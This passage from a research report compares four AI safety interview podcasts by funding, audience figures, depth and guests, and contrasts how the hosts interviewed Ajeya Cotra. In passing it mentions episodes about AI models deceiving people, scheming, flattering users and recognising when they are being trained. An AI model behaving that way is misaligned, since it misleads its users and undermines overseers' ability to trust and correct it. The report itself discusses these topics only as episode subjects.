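The 80,000 Hours Podcast and AXRP were also publishing long interviews about AI safety in 2021, as was The Cognitive Revolution by about 2023. Their guests have often appeared on FLI's show too. The four shows differ in their funding and in how much background knowledge listeners need.

### Three other interview shows

80,000 Hours, the career advice nonprofit, released its first podcast episode in June 2017, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Early guests included philosophers, economists and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In early 2025 the organization decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a person can. That November Michelle Hutchinson, who had taken over the podcast's strategy, wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Changes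 to the 80k podcast* that she expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI. She wanted to help people who have to make decisions about AI without a technical background, and people deciding where to work. By June 2026 the show had 338 episodes, typically two to four hours long, according to Podfriend's directory page *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

On AXRP, the AI X-risk (existential risk) Research Podcast, Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their papers and how the work might reduce that risk. Most episodes are technical, but some cover other topics, such as suing AI companies and property rights for AI. Filan's second, third and fourth guests were Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Evan Hubinger, who had all appeared on FLI's AI Alignment Podcast. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Lucas Perry's first guest on that series, appeared in episode 8 of AXRP. Perry's series appears to have ended in September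 2020, and AXRP had reached its seventh episode by May 2021, so listeners who missed Perry's series could soon turn to AXRP. No evidence turned up on how many did.

Nathan Labenz's The Cognitive Revolution is also technical, but follows current AI work more broadly. In the episode *Can We Stop AI Deception?*, for example, he and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research spend over two hours discussing a test of a method for making OpenAI's models less deceptive. The show is the most commercial of the four. Abramovitch estimated that it had cost $750,000 over two years, including Labenz's time, and earned $500,000 from sponsors and YouTube.

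| | FLI Podcast | 80,000 Hours Podcast | AXRP | The Cognitive Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and funding | FLI, a campaigning nonprofit; donations | 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit; donations | Daniel Filan; grants and listener donations | Nathan Labenz; sponsors and YouTube income |
| Start | December 2015 | June 2017 | By May 2021 | By about 2023 |
| Frequency | About weekly | Weekly | About monthly | No figure found |
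| Usual length | 65 minutes (median) | 2 to 4 hours | Perhaps 2 hours, judging by one transcript; some short interviews of about 20 minutes | Over 2 hours in the episode described above |
| Intended listener | Anyone concerned about powerful technologies | Decision makers and people choosing careers | People who want to understand research papers | People who follow AI closely |
| Transcripts | On the main site for interviews sampled from 2018 to 2022; none found for recent ones | Yes | Yes, with the host's additions in brackets | Yes, machine-made |
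| Latest audience figure | About 99,000 YouTube subscribers, films included (June 2026) | About 127,000 subscribers on Spotify, YouTube and Apple (November 2025) | No total; 82 subscribers on one app (early 2026) | None found |

The entries for intended listeners are partly inferences from the episodes, except for 80,000 Hours, which has described its audience in public.

### Comparing audiences

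No single measure covers all four shows. The two largest numbers in the table aren't directly comparable because FLI's covers only YouTube, while 80,000 Hours added up three platforms.

FLI seems to be ahead on YouTube subscribers. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its new video channel, AI in Context, had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as its main channel. The main channel, which carries the podcast, therefore had around 50,000 or fewer. However, FLI's figure is about a year newer, and many of its subscribers may have come for *Slaughterbots*.

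Time spent watching gives the opposite result. The 80,000 Hours Podcast had 374,880 hours of listening and viewing in 2024, of which about 20%, or 75,000 hours, was on YouTube. The estimate of 8 to 22 million viewer minutes for FLI's podcast equals 130,000 to 370,000 hours, but it covers everything in the playlist up to September 2025. Spread evenly over five years, that would be 27,000 to 73,000 hours a year. The five-year period is a guess, so the two shows might have been close in 2024. The gap was probably wider in 2025, when 80,000 Hours was on course for 560,000 hours across all platforms and YouTube's share reached 64% in June. 80,000 Hours cautioned that its YouTube audience might be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

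AI in Context's first long video, a 34-minute film about a scenario called AI 2027, had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing by the end of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*. That is roughly four to ten times the estimated YouTube viewing of FLI's entire podcast.

Subscriber counts are also a poor measure of listening. 80,000 Hours had 99,416 podcast subscribers at the end of 2024, and its total listening time that year averaged under four hours per subscriber. At two to four hours an episode, that is one or two of the 45 interviews it released. If FLI's 99,000 subscribers are similar, most of them rarely watch the podcast.

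The only AXRP figure in the same unit as an FLI figure is a modeled estimate. CastFox's *AXRP* page estimates 1,001 to 10,000 listeners per episode, compared with CastFox's 4,500 to 23,000 for FLI. The AXRP range looks like a standard size bracket, and the two ranges overlap, so they only hint that FLI's audience is larger. The hosting service Zencastr displayed 4,500 plays for the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)* three weeks after its release in July 2025, which gives a little support to the low end of FLI's range. Filan gives no total for AXRP, but in *Supporting the podcast* he tells listeners that the audience is small enough for one person's feedback to be informative. Filan's *AXRP* had 1,733 plays across 60 episodes on Castbox in early 2026, but Castbox is a minor app, so this count is almost no guide to the total.

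Hutchinson cites a 2023 survey by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy about what drew people to work on global catastrophic risks. Among those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited its podcast as an important part of that influence. No comparable result for FLI has turned up.

### Ajeya Cotra on three shows

AXRP and FLI both asked Ajeya Cotra about her 2020 draft report on when developers might be able to afford to train transformative AI, so her interviews are a good way to compare the hosts. Cotra, who wrote the report while at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that could make the economy grow about ten times faster. She started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 simple calculations per second.

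*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021) opens with basic questions about what Cotra's report was for and which decisions depended on it. Cotra then explains her six ways of estimating the computation needed. The lowest estimate is the number of calculations a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 over 30 years. The highest covers the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons. Three of the others assume that developers train a neural network about the size of a brain, with estimates from 10^31 to 10^38.

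Much of that spread comes from what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. A language model can get feedback on every word, but a program playing StarCraft may get none until the end of a ten-minute game. Filan asked whether this was closely related to noise in the gradient, the adjustment to the model calculated at each training step. Cotra said the two were different. If an image classifier got feedback on only 10% of its answers, researchers could make up for it by showing it more images in parallel. That doesn't help with a task like making coffee, where the steps have to happen in order and the result comes at the end.

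Filan then asked why the distinction mattered if the aim was just to add up computation. Cotra replied that she could estimate noise from existing AI tasks, but that horizons were getting longer. Atari systems in 2015 accounted for about the next 7 seconds, while StarCraft and Dota systems in 2020 accounted for the next 5 to 10 minutes.

Gus Docker's interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is less demanding and lasts about 55 minutes. He introduces himself as the host, so he had the job by 27 October 2022. He began by asking Cotra to explain each term in the report's title, and later asked her to define "inside view" and "outside view". She explained the horizon problem with a simple example in which training might cost 3,600 times as much if feedback comes every hour instead of every second. Docker asked no follow-up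 questions about it. Cotra did not go through the six estimates or explain how she had weighted them.

Docker spent more time on doubts a newcomer might have. He asked how AI could transform science within 20 years if it might take five years just to get an experiment approved. Cotra expected the first big effects in lightly regulated work such as programming and trading, and thought AI systems could later speed up physical work by designing better robots. He also asked whether training data would run out, which she considered one of the more likely ways her forecast could be wrong.

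The FLI podcast also gave listeners a newer forecast from Cotra, as of late 2022. Her median date had moved from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she had come to think that AI able to write software could speed up AI research without first learning new things as efficiently as people do. AXRP was still more useful for anyone who wanted to check her reasoning.

In both transcripts, Cotra states a formula the wrong way round. On FLI's show, she gives the chance of tails after ten heads in a row as 11/12, which is the chance of heads under the rule she is describing. On AXRP, she says that less data is needed as the variance of the feedback rises, when more is needed. Neither host caught the error, so AXRP's greater technical depth did not guarantee closer checking.

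80,000 Hours has interviewed Cotra at least three times. The January 2021 interview covered when transformative AI might arrive, the simulation argument and travel to other solar systems, according to Eevee's (2021) announcement, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. 80,000 Hours' *Accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*, from May 2023, covered topics including what drives an AI system develops in training and whether it would understand that it was being trained. The Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on how Artificial Intelligence Could Cause Catastrophe* had covered similar topics about six months earlier, with questions on long-term planning and whether AI could understand human psychology. When Cotra returned to 80,000 Hours in 2026, host Rob Wiblin opened with her earlier predictions that models would scheme more and flatter their users, then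 turned to disagreements about economic growth.

One guest can't represent four shows, and the FLI podcast has had other styles besides Docker's. Perry's 2018 interview with Hadfield-Menell, for example, would have fitted easily on AXRP.

### A poll in San Francisco

For his 2025 study of YouTube channels, Abramovitch also spent three days asking about 50 people who their favorite AI safety creator was, or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He met about 46 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday. The other four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety. He wrote in the study that "essentially, everyone" thought of Robert Miles first. In a later comment he dropped the "essentially" and added that The Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context were the next most popular. He gave no counts for either and did not say whether anyone mentioned FLI.

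Michaël Trazzi objected that the question favored Miles, who for about eight years had been practically the only "AI safety YouTuber". Nobody named Dwarkesh Patel, whose popular interview podcast often covers AI, even though Abramovitch's co-author had argued for including him in the study because of the important people he reaches. This suggests Trazzi was right about the wording. Respondents were probably deciding who counted as an AI safety YouTuber, and they could have left out FLI for the same reason while still listening to it every week.

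The poll is still some evidence about FLI. People thought of The Cognitive Revolution even though it is also a long interview show. FLI's show was apparently less prominent in this group, perhaps because listeners remember a host more easily than an institute. But Abramovitch acknowledged that the sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety, so the poll can't measure how well people know the podcast in Brussels, where FLI has campaigned, or among listeners with no connection to the field.

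### Competition and cooperation

These shows compete at least for listeners' time. Listening to one episode each of FLI's podcast, the 80,000 Hours Podcast and The Cognitive Revolution takes five to seven hours. They also share some guests. The Future of Life Institute interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in July 2025, and Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. When recruiting for its podcast, 80,000 Hours said it wanted to become "a more comprehensive media platform" on AGI and its governance, which is close to what FLI's show already covers.

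80,000 Hours lost some goodwill when its podcast switched its focus to AI. One listener commented on Hutchinson's post that they had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the switch. Commenters discussed several alternatives for serious interviews on other subjects, but did not name FLI's show. It might have suited them in 2020, when it covered more subjects, but it has since moved toward AI as well.

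The shows also cooperate often. FLI cross-posted Labenz's interview with Adam Gleave, the head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, who had been AXRP's first guest. In August 2025 FLI released an interview on preparing for AGI with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who mentioned the career guide he was writing for that organization. Labenz has cross-posted Wiblin's latest interview with Cotra on The Cognitive Revolution under the title *It's Crunch Time*.

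Filan interviewed Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, for about 20 minutes at an alignment workshop and released the episode in February 2025. Aguirre proposed that a license for advanced AI require an independent third party to check the system's risks before its release. They also discussed FLI's research grants, but not its podcast. The episode introduced AXRP's technical audience to FLI's policy work, which AXRP interviews do not usually cover.

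Cross-posting makes most sense when audiences differ, since anyone who follows both shows gets the same episode twice. Labenz's willingness to share is stronger evidence that the audiences differ than FLI's or 80,000 Hours's, because he depends partly on sponsors and could lose money if listeners went elsewhere. The other two want their ideas to spread, so they might share episodes even with a direct competitor.

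The podcast directory Rephonic lists five shows with audiences similar to FLI's, with the Dwarkesh Podcast first, and none of the three shows compared here is among them. Rephonic doesn't explain how it chose the five, and the list is short, so the audiences could still overlap heavily. FLI most likely competes with 80,000 Hours for people who already follow AI safety and have time for only one general interview show. AXRP is too specialized to replace FLI's current program for most listeners. A newcomer could reasonably start with Docker's interview with Cotra and then listen to Filan's.

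### ProHuman

80,000 Hours openly seeks listeners in government. It says in its recruitment notice, *Expression of interest*, that government and AI company employees regularly cite its episodes as useful. FLI has tried to reach that audience in another way, with ProHuman, a 2026 podcast made with the magazine Foreign Policy and The Elders, a group of former political leaders.

In each of the six listed episodes of The Elders' *ProHuman*, a member of the group questions an expert about governing AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, talks to the computer scientist Stuart Russell about which uses of AI countries should ban and how they could enforce a ban. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, discusses how governments could build trustworthy AI together. A minister who would not listen to an hour of Docker on AI timelines might listen to a former head of government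 discuss a problem they share. No audience figures for *ProHuman* have been found, so it is unknown whether any ministers have listened.
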